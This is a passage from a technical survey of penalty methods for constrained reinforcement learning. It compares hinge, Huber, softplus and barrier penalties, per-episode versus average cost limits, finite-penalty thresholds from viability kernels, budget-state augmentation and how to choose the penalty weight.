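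The table compares the penalties in the running example, with $\nu = 0.1$ for Huber and $\tau = 0.02$ for softplus. For the log barrier, $t$ replaces the weight.

| Penalty | Best p, weight 2 | Best p, weight 10 | Best p, weight 100 | Fastest change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | a jump |
| Quadratic | 0.550 | 0.350 | 0.305 | 2κ |
| Huber-type | 0.350 | 0.310 | 0.301 | κ/ν |
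| Softplus | 0.300 | 0.256 | 0.208 | κ/(4τ) |
| Log barrier | 0 | 0.200 | 0.290 | t³ |

A larger weight brings the quadratic, Huber and barrier policies closer to the limit, but moves the softplus policy steadily away from it. Softplus recovers the exact solution only as $\tau$ goes to zero. For the Huber penalty, either a smaller $\nu$ or a larger $\kappa$ moves the policy toward the exact solution.

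### What a smaller offset costs

The last column of the table gives the steepest slope of each curve. This slope largely determines $L$, the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, which is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the policy changes. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the step size exceeds $2/L$.

In the running example with $\kappa = 10$, a step size of 0.01 and exact gradients, $p$ keeps swinging between 0.215 and 0.305 under the plain hinge. Under the Huber penalty with $\nu = 0.1$, $p$ moves to 0.31 as soon as it reaches the ramp and stays there. Training with the Huber penalty is stable for any step size $\eta$ below $2\nu/\kappa$. The overshoot is $\nu\lambda^*/\kappa$, so under this stability condition it must be larger than $\eta\lambda^*/2$, and halving that lower bound requires halving the step size.

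The quadratic penalty has the same trade-off, because near the limit a Huber penalty is a quadratic one with weight $\kappa/(2\nu)$. Near the limit, a quadratic penalty of weight 50 matches the Huber penalty above, but at $p = 1$ its slope is 70, whereas the Huber slope never exceeds 10. One gradient step from $p = 1$ with step size 0.01 would lower $p$ by 0.69 under the quadratic penalty and by 0.09 under the Huber penalty.

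For general smooth problems, Liu and Xu calculate that the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the Huber-penalized gradient grows as $\kappa/\nu$. Their guarantee holds only if $\nu$ shrinks in proportion to the target accuracy $\epsilon$, so $L$ grows as $1/\epsilon$. Finding an approximate stationary point of a smooth nonconvex function is known to take at least on the order of $L\epsilon^{-4}$ noisy gradients, which here becomes $\epsilon^{-5}$. They conjecture that no penalty-based method can do better in total, counting both gradients and constraint values.

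The squared hinge has a worse rate. Because its weight must grow as $1/\epsilon$, Yang and colleagues estimate that existing analyses would give a rate of $\epsilon^{-12}$ when the objective and constraints have kinks. When they are smooth, an earlier squared-hinge method achieves $\epsilon^{-7}$.

The augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty, as the method of Belouadah and colleagues does. The multiplier can remove the offset, so the quadratic weight can stay constant. *Stochastic Smoothed Primal-Dual Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization with Linear Inequality Constraints* (Huang, Zhang and Alacaoglu, 2025) proves a rate of $\epsilon^{-4}$ for such a method using one sampled gradient per step. The proof requires constraints that are linear in the trained variables. A CMDP's cost limit is not linear in a network's weights, so the result does not cover neural policies.

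### Complexity results from 2025

Three papers from 2025 give convergence rates for penalty methods with nonconvex objectives and constraints known only through samples. All three use a constant penalty weight and guarantee an approximate KKT point, or a point close to one, but they differ in how they handle the kink in the penalty function.

Yang and colleagues keep the plain hinge and use ordinary stochastic gradient steps. Chen and colleagues smooth the hinge and add momentum in two algorithms, SONEX and ALEXR2. SONEX has a single loop and is for smooth objectives and constraints. ALEXR2 also handles functions with kinks by smoothing the whole penalized objective a second time. It has two loops because each momentum step requires approximately solving an inner problem. Liu and Xu combine Huber smoothing with the SPIDER estimator.

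| Method | Penalty | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, single loop | Hinge | Weakly convex functions; constraint gradients bounded away from zero at violating points; stable samples | Close to an approximate KKT point that meets the limits | ε⁻⁶ iterations |
| Chen and colleagues, SONEX | Smoothed hinge | Smooth functions; independent constraint gradients at violating points; stable samples | Approximate KKT point | ε⁻⁵ iterations |
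| Chen and colleagues, ALEXR2 | Smoothed hinge | Weakly convex functions; independent constraint gradients at violating points | Close to an approximate KKT point | ε⁻⁵ iterations, up to logarithms |
| Liu and Xu, SPIDER type | Huber | Weakly convex functions on a bounded set; a Slater-type condition at slightly violating points; stable samples | Close to an approximate KKT point | ε⁻⁴ gradients, ε⁻⁶ constraint values |

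The "stable samples" assumption, discussed earlier, holds for a policy's episodes only if the algorithm reweights them. ALEXR2 does not need this assumption, but its updates still evaluate successive weights on the same batch.

Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the work by 64 at a rate of $\epsilon^{-6}$ and by 32 at $\epsilon^{-5}$, but the constants can matter more. Yang and colleagues' bound also grows as $\delta^{-6}$, where $\delta$ measures how far the constraint gradients stay from zero at points that violate the constraints. Chen and colleagues' bound grows as $\delta^{-4}$. For a saturated policy with $\delta \approx 0.0003$, the change from $\delta^{-6}$ to $\delta^{-4}$ reduces the bound by a factor of about ten million, but $\delta^{-4}$ is still about $10^{14}$.

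The nearby point in the theorem of Yang and colleagues meets the limits exactly, whereas with smoothing it may exceed them by an amount of order $\epsilon$. The difference is small in practice, because training returns a policy that is only within about $\epsilon$ of that point and may exceed the cost limit in either case.

Chen and colleagues also compared the penalties empirically. On two fairness datasets, they trained a small network to rank examples well while keeping error rates similar across groups. ALEXR2 ranked better than earlier methods with a plain or squared hinge, at similar levels of violation. But unlike the plain hinge method, ALEXR2 used Adam-type updates, so the smoothing may not explain the improvement. The driving experiment is a fairer test of the penalty because both methods used Adam-type updates. There, the smoothed hinge gave higher accuracy on the new task than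 the squared hinge, with similar violations.

### Tightening the limit

A designer who knows the overshoot can subtract it from the limit in advance, a technique control engineers call a backoff. In the running example with $\nu = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 2$, training with a limit of 0.25 instead of 0.3 puts the policy at exactly 0.3.

The exact backoff, $\nu\lambda^*/\kappa$, depends on the unknown multiplier. But a Huber penalty whose weight exceeds $\lambda^*$ overshoots by less than $\nu$, so a backoff of $\nu$ is enough. The policy's expected cost then settles below the true limit by $\nu(1 - \lambda^*/\kappa)$. With $\nu = 0.1$ and $\lambda^* = 1$, this gap is 0.05 at $\kappa = 2$ and 0.09 at $\kappa = 10$. A backoff of $\nu$ fails when the limit is small, because no policy can meet a limit of 0.03 tightened by 0.1. The overshoot of a quadratic penalty can't be bounded in a similar way unless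 the designer has a bound on $\lambda^*$.

Another option is to measure the overshoot. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) do something similar for a different purpose, which is to keep a chemical process within its limits throughout a run with high probability. They train the control policy with a quadratic penalty, simulate many runs, and set an initial backoff for each constraint from the spread of the simulated values. They then multiply all the backoffs by a common factor, which they adjust by bisection until a lower confidence bound on the probability of a safe run equals the target.

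The same search could correct the overshoot from smoothing. After training, the designer would measure the policy's average cost on new episodes, shift the training limit by the difference between that average and the true limit, and train again. This does not require knowing $\lambda^*$, and it also corrects for sampling noise and a biased cost critic, since both affect the measured cost. It requires several training runs, or one long run with pauses for measurement, and enough new episodes to measure the cost accurately. Petsagkourakis and colleagues assume a model of the process that can generate these episodes offline. Without a simulator, measuring an unsafe policy means running it on the real system and incurring its costs there.

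### Smoothing error and sampling error

In reinforcement learning, even the plain hinge is not exact, because the algorithm has only an estimate of the cost, so the question is how much error smoothing adds. A Huber penalty is the average of plain hinges whose limits are spread evenly from $d$ to $d + \nu$. Smoothing therefore raises the cost at which training settles by about $\nu/2$ when $\nu$ is small compared with the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the batch's average cost.

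The table shows where the running example settles when $\kappa = 10$. It uses the same Gaussian approximation as before, with separate batches for the weight and the gradient.

| Episodes per batch | Hinge | Huber, ν = 0.01 | Huber, ν = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.245 | 0.249 | 0.281 |
| 1,000 | 0.282 | 0.286 | 0.307 |
| 10,000 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0.310 |
| Exact costs | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.310 |

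With 100 episodes, the wider Huber penalty comes closest to the limit. Noise makes the policy too cautious under a heavily weighted hinge, and the overshoot from smoothing partly cancels this effect. With 10,000 episodes, the wider Huber penalty is the least accurate of the three and the only one over the limit. At $\kappa = 2\lambda^*$, noise does not make the policy too cautious, and a Huber penalty with $\nu = 0.1$ settles at an expected cost of 0.35 for any batch size.

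The log barrier is much more sensitive to noise. With $t = 20$ and exact costs, the policy settles at 0.25. With batches of 100 episodes, that policy's estimated cost would exceed the limit in about one batch in eight, where the slope is 20 instead of 1. This makes the average slope far too high, so the policy settles at about 0.21.

For a policy trained on batches of this size, losing exactness is a minor concern as long as $\nu$ is well below $\sigma$, which is about 0.046 here. With $\kappa = 10$ and exact costs, a ramp of width 0.01 causes an overshoot of 0.001. Reducing the shift from noise to 0.001 would take about 345,000 episodes per update.

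Exactness matters more when the algorithm can evaluate the constraint without sampling. Liu and Xu used the full dataset at every step on a fairness problem and varied $\nu$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$. The final violation closely followed $\nu$. Most of their experiments use $\nu = 10^{-5}$, but measuring the expected cost to that precision in the running example would take about two billion episodes.

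## Penalizing each violation instead of the average

Penalizing each unsafe episode, instead of the amount by which the average exceeds the limit, changes the limit that training enforces. A large enough penalty per violation drives violations toward zero, which suits a limit that allows none but is too strict for one that allows some. In a deterministic environment, a finite penalty can be enough to rule out violations entirely, but there may be no such penalty when outcomes are random.

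### Four limits and their penalties

In the running example, a risky episode exceeds the limit of 0.3 by 0.7, and a safe episode doesn't exceed it. A hinge on each episode's cost therefore averages $0.7p$, and the objective is

$$p - 0.7\kappa p = p(1 - 0.7\kappa).$$

The best policy always takes the risk when $\kappa$ is below 1.43 and never takes it above 1.43. If every episode must cost at most 0.3, never taking the risk is correct, so the penalty is exact for $\kappa$ above 1.43. If only the average cost must stay at or below 0.3, never taking the risk gives up the entire achievable reward of 0.3. The expected per-episode hinge penalty here is $0.7\kappa p$, which is linear in $p$, so no $\kappa$ makes $p = 0.3$ the unique optimum. A hinge on a batch average reduces to this per-episode hinge when each batch has one episode.

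The table compares four limits a designer might want, treating the risky action as a visit to an unsafe state.

| Limit | Best p | Matching penalty | Exactness threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.3 | 0.3 | κ times the excess of the expected cost | 1 |
| Cost at most 0.3 in every episode | 0 | κ times each episode's excess | 1.43 |
| At most 5% of episodes over 0.3 | 0.05 | κ times the excess of the violation probability over 5% | 1 |
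| Never enter the unsafe state | 0 | κ for each entry | 1 |

A limit on the probability of violation resembles a limit on expected cost, because that probability is the expected value of a variable that is 1 when an episode leaves the safe set and 0 otherwise. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses this to write both limits as constraints on the expected value of a function of the whole episode. The best policy may again have to randomize, so the matching penalty is a hinge on the estimated probability.

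They also note that a limit on expected cumulative cost can imply a limit on the probability of violation, but that the two are not equivalent. For example, the probability that an episode has any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping that number below 0.05 keeps the probability below 5%. But a policy that enters the unsafe set in 1% of episodes and stays for 50 steps each time meets the 5% limit on probability even though its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, ten times the limit.

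A designer can remove this difference by counting only the first unsafe step, but the state must then record whether one has already occurred in the episode. Petsagkourakis and colleagues instead penalize the square of each step's violation. This penalty measures the size of violations, not how many episodes contain one, so their search over tightened limits has to enforce the probability constraint.

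### How an average limit lets safe episodes pay for unsafe ones

An average limit has the opposite weakness, because low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is well within a limit of 25, but one in ten episodes has a cost four times the limit.

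They tested five standard algorithms on PointGoal1, a simulated task in which a robot drives to goals among hazards. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits expected cost at each update, had a mean cost of 19, below the limit of 25. The cost averaged 139 in its worst tenth of episodes, which implies an average of about 6 in the rest. CPO earned a return of only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the three best-performing algorithms. Those three exceeded the limit even on average, with mean costs of 47 to 52.

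The same trade can occur between starting positions. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a double pendulum in a deterministic simulation. Agents trained with CPO or a Lagrangian method favored the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the cost limit on average, but the cost varied widely between episodes.

For the same reason, an average limit is a poor fit for a language model whose harm limit should hold for each prompt.

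### A finite penalty that rules out failure

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that a finite penalty can enforce the strictest limit, which is never to enter a failure state. Some states are not failures themselves but lead to failure whatever the agent does, like a car that is too close to a wall to stop. They call the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever the viability kernel. Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

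- The current state and action determine the next state.
- Rewards are bounded.
- An episode that reaches a failure state stays failed.
- From any state outside the viability kernel, failure occurs within $T_f$ steps, whatever the agent does.

The theorem gives a finite threshold $\kappa^*$ for the penalty on failure. For every penalty $\kappa > \kappa^*$, all optimal policies of the penalized problem avoid failure from every state where this is possible. They also earn the highest reward of any policy that never fails.

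The proof compares states inside and outside the viability kernel. From a state inside, the agent can avoid the penalty, so the value of the best safe policy does not depend on $\kappa$. From a state outside, the agent fails within $T_f$ steps and loses at least $\kappa\gamma^{T_f}$ after discounting. If $\kappa$ is large enough, every state outside has a lower optimal value than every state inside, so no optimal policy leaves the kernel. Policies that stay inside never incur the penalty, so the penalized problem ranks them by reward alone.

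With discrete time steps, the threshold is

$$\kappa^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}} - R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right].$$

Here $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward per step outside the kernel and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of the safe problem inside it. $R_{\text{leave}}$ is the highest reward for an action that leaves the kernel or is taken outside it, and $R_{\text{stay}}$ is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the agent inside. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T_f = 10$, the threshold is at most about 13.

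The Slater condition cannot hold here, because no policy can have less than zero risk. Exactness can then fail at every weight, as in the earlier example with reward $x$ and cost $x^2$, but the bounded time to failure prevents this. If a policy leaves the viability kernel at step $t$, the extra reward it gains and the penalty it incurs both shrink in proportion to $\gamma^t$, so the extra reward per unit of discounted risk stays bounded. This is the condition in the exactness test of Jiao and colleagues.

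Massiani and colleagues explain why their theorem is stronger than strong duality. Under strong duality, policies that break the limit can still tie with the constrained optimum, as in the running example. With a risk limit of zero, the problem becomes an ordinary one restricted to the viability kernel. It has a deterministic solution, and every penalty above the threshold works.

When the limit is zero, a hinge penalty is also the same as a reward penalty. Cost is never negative, so $\max(0, J_c - 0) = J_c$, and subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation gives the hinge penalty. The algorithm doesn't have to estimate which side of the limit the policy is on, so the sampled penalty is unbiased, and the penalty no longer has a kink at the limit.

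### How the threshold depends on the horizon

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a simpler threshold under similar assumptions. The agent receives $-C$ at every step after a violation, rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and $H^*$ is the longest time from a point of no return to the violation. Optimal policies take only safe actions if

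$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

The condition compares the best unsafe outcome with the worst safe one. An unsafe action earns at most $r_{\max}$ per step for $H^*$ steps and then $-C$ per step forever, while a safe action earns at least $r_{\min}$ per step forever. The table gives the threshold as a single penalty, $C/(1-\gamma)$, applied at the time of the violation, for rewards between 0 and 1.

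| Steps from point of no return to violation | Penalty, γ = 0.9 | Penalty, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 11 |
| 50 | 1,930 | 65 |
| 100 | 376,000 | 173 |

The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay because the agent discounts a distant failure. Massiani and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing the earlier of two linked failures. If the penalty arrives 10 steps after the point of no return instead of 100, the threshold at $\gamma = 0.9$ falls from 376,000 to 19. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) also derives a condition on the penalty weight from the horizon $H^*$ and the reward range.

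These thresholds don't depend on the multiplier, but they require $H^*$, which the designer usually has to guess. Thomas and colleagues estimate the reward range during training and use their formula to set the penalty, while the agent plans 10 steps ahead with a learned model. On four simulated robot tasks, their algorithm had far fewer violations than several model-free methods and earned similar or better reward. When they raised $C$ by hand, violations fell further but the agent learned the task more slowly. The theorem guarantees no loss of reward only for the optimal policy, not during training.

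### Random outcomes and unavoidable risk

When outcomes are random, violations can persist under every finite penalty, even if the agent could avoid all risk. In the earlier example with reward $x$ and cost $x^2$, let $x$ be a speed and $x^2$ the probability of a crash. With a penalty of $\kappa$ per crash, the best speed is again $1/(2\kappa)$ for any $\kappa$ above one half, so the crash probability is $1/(4\kappa^2)$, which is never zero. This may not matter in practice, because a penalty of 100 reduces the crash probability to 0.0025%.

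Unavoidable risk causes a more serious problem. If every action can lead to failure, no policy meets a limit of zero violations, and even the safest one incurs the penalty. Raising the penalty then changes which policy is best. Suppose one action earns 1 and fails 0.20% of the time, while another earns nothing and fails 0.19% of the time. A penalty above 10,000 makes the second action optimal. This is the right choice if the designer wants the lowest possible risk, but a designer who accepts a 1% risk loses all the reward. Massiani and colleagues expect such losses and suggest limiting the risk instead.

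Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, define a safe policy as one that minimizes the probability of reaching an unsafe state. For tasks without discounting that end in either a goal or an unsafe state, they prove that any reward at unsafe states below

$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

makes the optimal policy safe. Here $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, and $C$, called controllability, measures how much the choice of policy changes the risk. In the example with two actions, $D = 1$ and $C = 0.0001$, so the formula gives $-10{,}000$, which matches the threshold.

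Controllability needs a different definition in most tasks. *ROSARL* defines it as the smallest difference in risk between any two policies, maximized over states, which is zero whenever two different policies are equally safe. The proof needs only the gap between the safest policies and the rest. With continuous actions this gap can also be zero, as in the speed example, and the formula then gives no finite penalty. *ROSARL* also states that any penalty smaller than the formula's leads to unsafe policies whatever the rewards, which is too strong. If the reward is 1 at the goal and −0.1 per step, and the agent can reach the goal with certainty in a few steps, a penalty of 1 is enough, although the formula may require 10 or more.

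In practice, *ROSARL* avoids estimating $D$ and $C$ by using the spread between the highest and lowest values the agent has learned. The method initially treats the environment as fully controllable, and the penalty grows as the agent fails.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random dynamics that would keep the agent away from any action with a failure probability of at least $p$. As written, it gives no finite threshold for $C$. The condition on $C$ requires $q\gamma^H > p$, where $q$ is the least probability that such an action leads to failure within $H$ steps, but the definitions imply $q \le p$. A tighter bound wouldn't be enough to fix this, because a fixed penalty weighs reward against risk. If one action is just under the permitted risk and another just over it, a small difference in reward can lead the agent to choose the riskier one.

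### Tracking the remaining budget

A limit on each episode's total cost creates another problem, because whether an action is acceptable depends on how much cost the episode has already accumulated. Suppose an agent makes ten identical decisions per episode, each risky action earns 1 and costs 1, and no episode may cost more than 3. If the agent cannot tell how many risky actions it has taken or how many decisions have passed, it must choose the risky action with the same probability $q$ every time. With any $q$ above zero, some episodes will include four or more risky actions and exceed the limit, so only $q = 0$ meets it.

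If the agent knows its remaining budget, it can take three risks and then stop. The table compares the two agents when both train with a hinge on each episode's cost.

| Weight κ | Reward without budget | Episodes over the limit | Reward with budget | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 31% | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3% | 3 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 3 | 0 |

When its state includes the budget, the agent finds the right policy for every $\kappa$ above 1, since a fourth risk earns 1 but incurs a penalty of $\kappa$. If the state omits the budget, larger weights make the agent more cautious, but no finite weight is exact, because the chance of four risks shrinks much faster than the reward as $q$ gets small.

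Adding the budget to the state makes the limit Markovian, meaning that the current state contains everything the agent needs to choose its next action. Sootla and colleagues apply this idea to standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Without discounting of costs, the remaining budget $z$ starts at the limit $d$ and falls with each cost:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t.$$

Their method minimizes a task cost instead of maximizing a reward, and it replaces that cost with a constant $n$ whenever $z$ is negative. Whether the replacement happens depends only on the current augmented state, so the Bellman equation holds and any standard algorithm can train on the new problem. They prove that if a policy is optimal for infinite $n$ and has finite cost, it also solves the problem in which every episode meets the limit with probability one. For finite $n$, they prove only that the optimal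 values converge to those of the infinite case as $n$ grows.

A finite penalty should be exact if the dynamics are deterministic. Because costs are never negative, an overspent budget stays overspent, so a negative $z$ is a failure state in the sense of Massiani and colleagues. Their theorem then gives a finite threshold if every episode that can no longer avoid overspending overspends within a fixed number of steps. The speed example shows why this doesn't extend to all random problems.

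Two earlier papers use the same technique for problems that allow a limited number of damaging events. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) turns a limit of $M$ events into a limit of zero on the enlarged state space, but the agent then has to learn safe behavior for every remaining budget. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) argues that policies based only on the state and remaining budget are sufficient. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the budget at run time, deriving a cost threshold for each action from the remaining budget and time.

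Whether a policy needs a budget state depends on the type of cost limit. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) claims that a budget state is often crucial for average limits too. But when reward and cost have the same discount factor, adding one cannot raise the best achievable reward under an average limit, because a policy that sees only the current state can match the occupancy measure of any policy with memory. A budget state may still help a network with limited capacity or make training easier.

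Sootla and colleagues tested the budget state and the penalty separately. On the double pendulum, the agent without the budget state left much of its budget unused and performed the task worse, as in the example with ten decisions. On a pendulum that always started near the same position, removing the budget state mattered little because episodes used their budgets at similar rates. Raising the penalty $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of costly episodes, but values of 10,000 and above produced new ones. The researchers attribute these to numerical problems, since such penalties were far larger than the ordinary task costs, which were between 0 and 1.

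Tetteh and Fleming found a harder case in navigation. They tested four settings of a budget state and penalty, along with three other families of stricter constraints. On PointGoal1, stronger penalties drove return toward zero, while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. But in two simulated running tasks, several methods brought the worst tenth within the limit without losing most of the return, including an ordinary Lagrangian method trained with a lower limit on average cost. They suggest the difference depends on how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. If such episodes are rare, changing the penalty may not help.

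### Violations by neural policies

Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for a neural policy. Their proof assumes that the agent can choose its behavior outside the viability kernel without affecting its behavior inside, but in a neural network the same weights determine both.

Common network policies also cannot reach zero violations, because a softmax gives every action a positive probability. Training slows as the policy becomes safer because the softmax saturates. In the running example with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and a per-episode hinge of weight 2, $p$ is still about 0.00025 after 10,000 steps with exact gradients and a step size of 1. An entropy bonus of temperature 0.1 would stop $p$ from falling below about 0.018.

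Small probabilities of violation at each step add up over long episodes. An agent that takes an unsafe action with probability 0.001 at each step does so at least once in 63% of 1,000-step episodes. Choosing the most likely action after training removes violations caused by random sampling, but also removes the randomness that may be needed to meet an average or probability limit.

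## Choosing a weight when the multiplier is unknown and moves

A hinge penalty needs a weight above the multiplier $\lambda^*$, which depends on the solution that training is supposed to find. A designer can bound $\lambda^*$ in advance, raise the weight during training, or let the algorithm learn a multiplier. A very large weight would remove the need to estimate $\lambda^*$, but it makes training slow and noisy. Any choice can also become wrong later, because $\lambda^*$ moves when rewards, costs or the limit change.

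### The Slater bound

Let $\bar\pi$ be a policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a margin $\xi$, and let $J_r^*$ be the best reward within the limit. When the duality gap is zero, no policy scores more than $J_r^*$ on the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$. For $\bar\pi$ this means

$$J_r(\bar\pi) + \lambda^*\xi \;\le\; J_r^*, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda^* \;\le\; \frac{J_r^* - J_r(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

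On the graph of the perturbation function $v$, the bound is the slope of the line joining the safe policy's point to the point at the limit. In the running example, the bound equals $\lambda^*$ because $v$ is a straight line. If $v$ bends, a very cautious policy gives a loose bound. For example, after adding the third action from earlier (reward 0.6, cost 0.3) and setting the limit at 0.5, the best reward is 0.714 and $\lambda^*$ is 0.571. The bound is 1.43 if the safe policy always plays safe and 0.571 if it always takes the third action.

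A policy close to the limit therefore gives a better bound, but one that is harder to measure. In the running example, a policy with $p = 0.29$ has a margin of 0.01. The average cost of 1,000 episodes has a standard error of 0.014, so the designer could not tell whether the margin is positive.

The bound also requires $J_r^*$, which is unknown until the problem is solved. One substitute is the reward of an agent trained without any limit, which is at least $J_r^*$ if training finds the best policy. In the running example, this gives a bound of 1/0.3, or 3.3. Another substitute is the largest reward the problem allows. Bai and colleagues scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1, so the numerator is at most 1. They also tighten the limits slightly, by at most half of the margin $\varphi$ of some safe policy. At least $\varphi/2$ remains, so their bound on the sum of the multipliers is $2/\varphi$.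 During training they let the multipliers range up to $4/\varphi$, which is 20 in their simulated queue, where $\varphi = 0.2$.

None of these bounds is safe for a neural policy, because their derivation assumes a zero duality gap. With four risk levels, the Slater bound was 0.667, but the hinge penalty needed a weight of 11.

### The multiplier of a single update

P3O's exactness theorem concerns the multiplier of the problem that each update solves, and this can be much larger than $\lambda^*$. Suppose one update can lower the expected cost by at most 1 unit or raise the reward by at most 1 unit, and that the two gradients are perpendicular. If the policy is over the limit by $x$ units, correcting this fully uses up part of the allowed movement, and the update can then raise the reward by only $\sqrt{1-x^2}$. The multiplier is the rate at which this gain shrinks as $x$ grows:

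$$\frac{x}{\sqrt{1-x^2}}.$$

The multiplier is 0.58 when the excess is 0.5 of the most that one update can remove, 2.1 at 0.9 and 7.0 at 0.99, and it grows without bound as this fraction approaches 1.

A weight below this multiplier does little harm because it only delays the correction. With $\kappa = 2$ and an excess of 0.99, the update moves along the penalized gradient and removes 0.89 units of cost. A weight of 2 is ample for the next update to remove the remaining 0.1. However, a weight below the $\lambda^*$ of the whole problem leaves the policy permanently over the limit.

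### What a very large weight costs

Zhang and colleagues give one argument against a large $\kappa$. With $m$ cost limits, their bound on the error from keeping the visited states fixed is of order $\kappa m\sqrt\delta$, where $\delta$ is the KL divergence between the old and new policies. For small steps, the KL divergence grows with the square of the step length, so a weight ten times larger needs steps ten times shorter to keep the same bound.

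Zhang and colleagues conclude that too large a weight lowers performance, but this does not follow from the bound alone. It limits the error in the *value* of the penalized objective. Once $\kappa$ exceeds the update's multiplier, a larger $\kappa$ does not change which policy the update aims for. A second bound limits how far that policy's true cost can exceed the limit. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, take it from earlier work on constrained policy optimization:

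$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. This bound does not contain $\kappa$.

The damage comes from the steps gradient training takes on the way. Near the limit, the weight on cost switches between 0 and $\kappa$. It still averages $\lambda^*$, but its variance is $\lambda^*(\kappa - \lambda^*)$. The table shows the effect in the running example. Its last column assumes exact costs and a step size at which one penalized step lowers $p$ by 0.01.

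| Weight κ | Share of updates with penalty | Standard deviation of the weight on cost | Steps from p = 0 to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 3 | 270 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 10 | 2,970 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 32 | 29,970 |

Using the general Slater bound of 1,000 from the earlier example with $\gamma = 0.99$ would require a thousand times as many steps as guessing 2. A larger step size would speed up training, but each penalized step would push the policy far below the limit.

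Methods that learn a multiplier have a similar problem with the cap they put on it. Belouadah and colleagues bound the number of steps their algorithm, CSPO, needs to reach an approximate stationary point. The bound contains the square of the cap, the cube of a smoothness constant and the square of a gradient bound, and both constants grow with the cap. Doubling a large cap can therefore multiply the bound by up to $2^7 = 128$. The cap must still exceed $\lambda^*$, so setting it from a loose Slater bound can also greatly increase the bound on the number of steps.

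### Schedules that raise the weight

P3O can start with a small weight and multiply it by a constant $\rho > 1$ after every gradient step until it reaches a maximum, $\kappa_{\max}$. The weight increases whether or not the policy is over the cost limit. Starting from 1 with $\rho = 1.01$, the weight reaches 30 after about 340 steps. The schedule makes the starting weight unimportant, but the designer still has to choose $\kappa_{\max}$, which is as hard as choosing $\kappa$.

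Zhang and colleagues also propose using a fixed weight with normalized advantages, which are estimated advantages rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This removes the dependence on units. In the running example, doubling the risky action's reward doubles both $\lambda^*$ and the standard deviation of the reward advantages, so the threshold stays at 1. In general, the threshold after normalization is $\lambda^*$ times the standard deviation of the cost advantages, divided by that of the reward advantages. Both standard deviations change as the policy learns. If the agent stops exploring actions with very different rewards, and the reward spread falls to a tenth while the cost spread stays the same, the threshold rises tenfold.

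Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization (EPO), by Gao and colleagues, weights the penalty by $1/\mu$ and lowers $\mu$ during training. They prove that if each stage finds the global optimum, lowering $\mu$ never increases the violation. With a purely linear penalty, the solution is exact once $\mu$ falls below $1/\lambda^*$. EPO uses a quadratic penalty for large violations because they argue that a linear one is too weak to bring a badly unsafe policy back within the limit quickly. For small violations the penalty is linear, as exactness requires.

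The version that they run replaces the hinge with a softplus, which is no longer exact, and multiplies the weight by $e^x$, where $x$ is the excess cost. Near the limit, the weight on the cost gradient is

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\,e^{x}\,\text{sigmoid}(x),$$

which equals $1/(2\mu)$ at the limit. So the policy settles at the limit only if $1/\mu = 2\lambda^*$, and each further reduction in $\mu$ pushes it lower. In the running example, the policy settles at $p = 0.30$ for $1/\mu = 2$, at 0.15 for 2.5 and at 0.04 for 3, and it never takes the risk for 4. Gao and colleagues normalize the excess before they apply the formula, which changes these numbers but not their direction. EPO's policies did stay well below the limit on five locomotion tasks in the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, though not on four navigation tasks.

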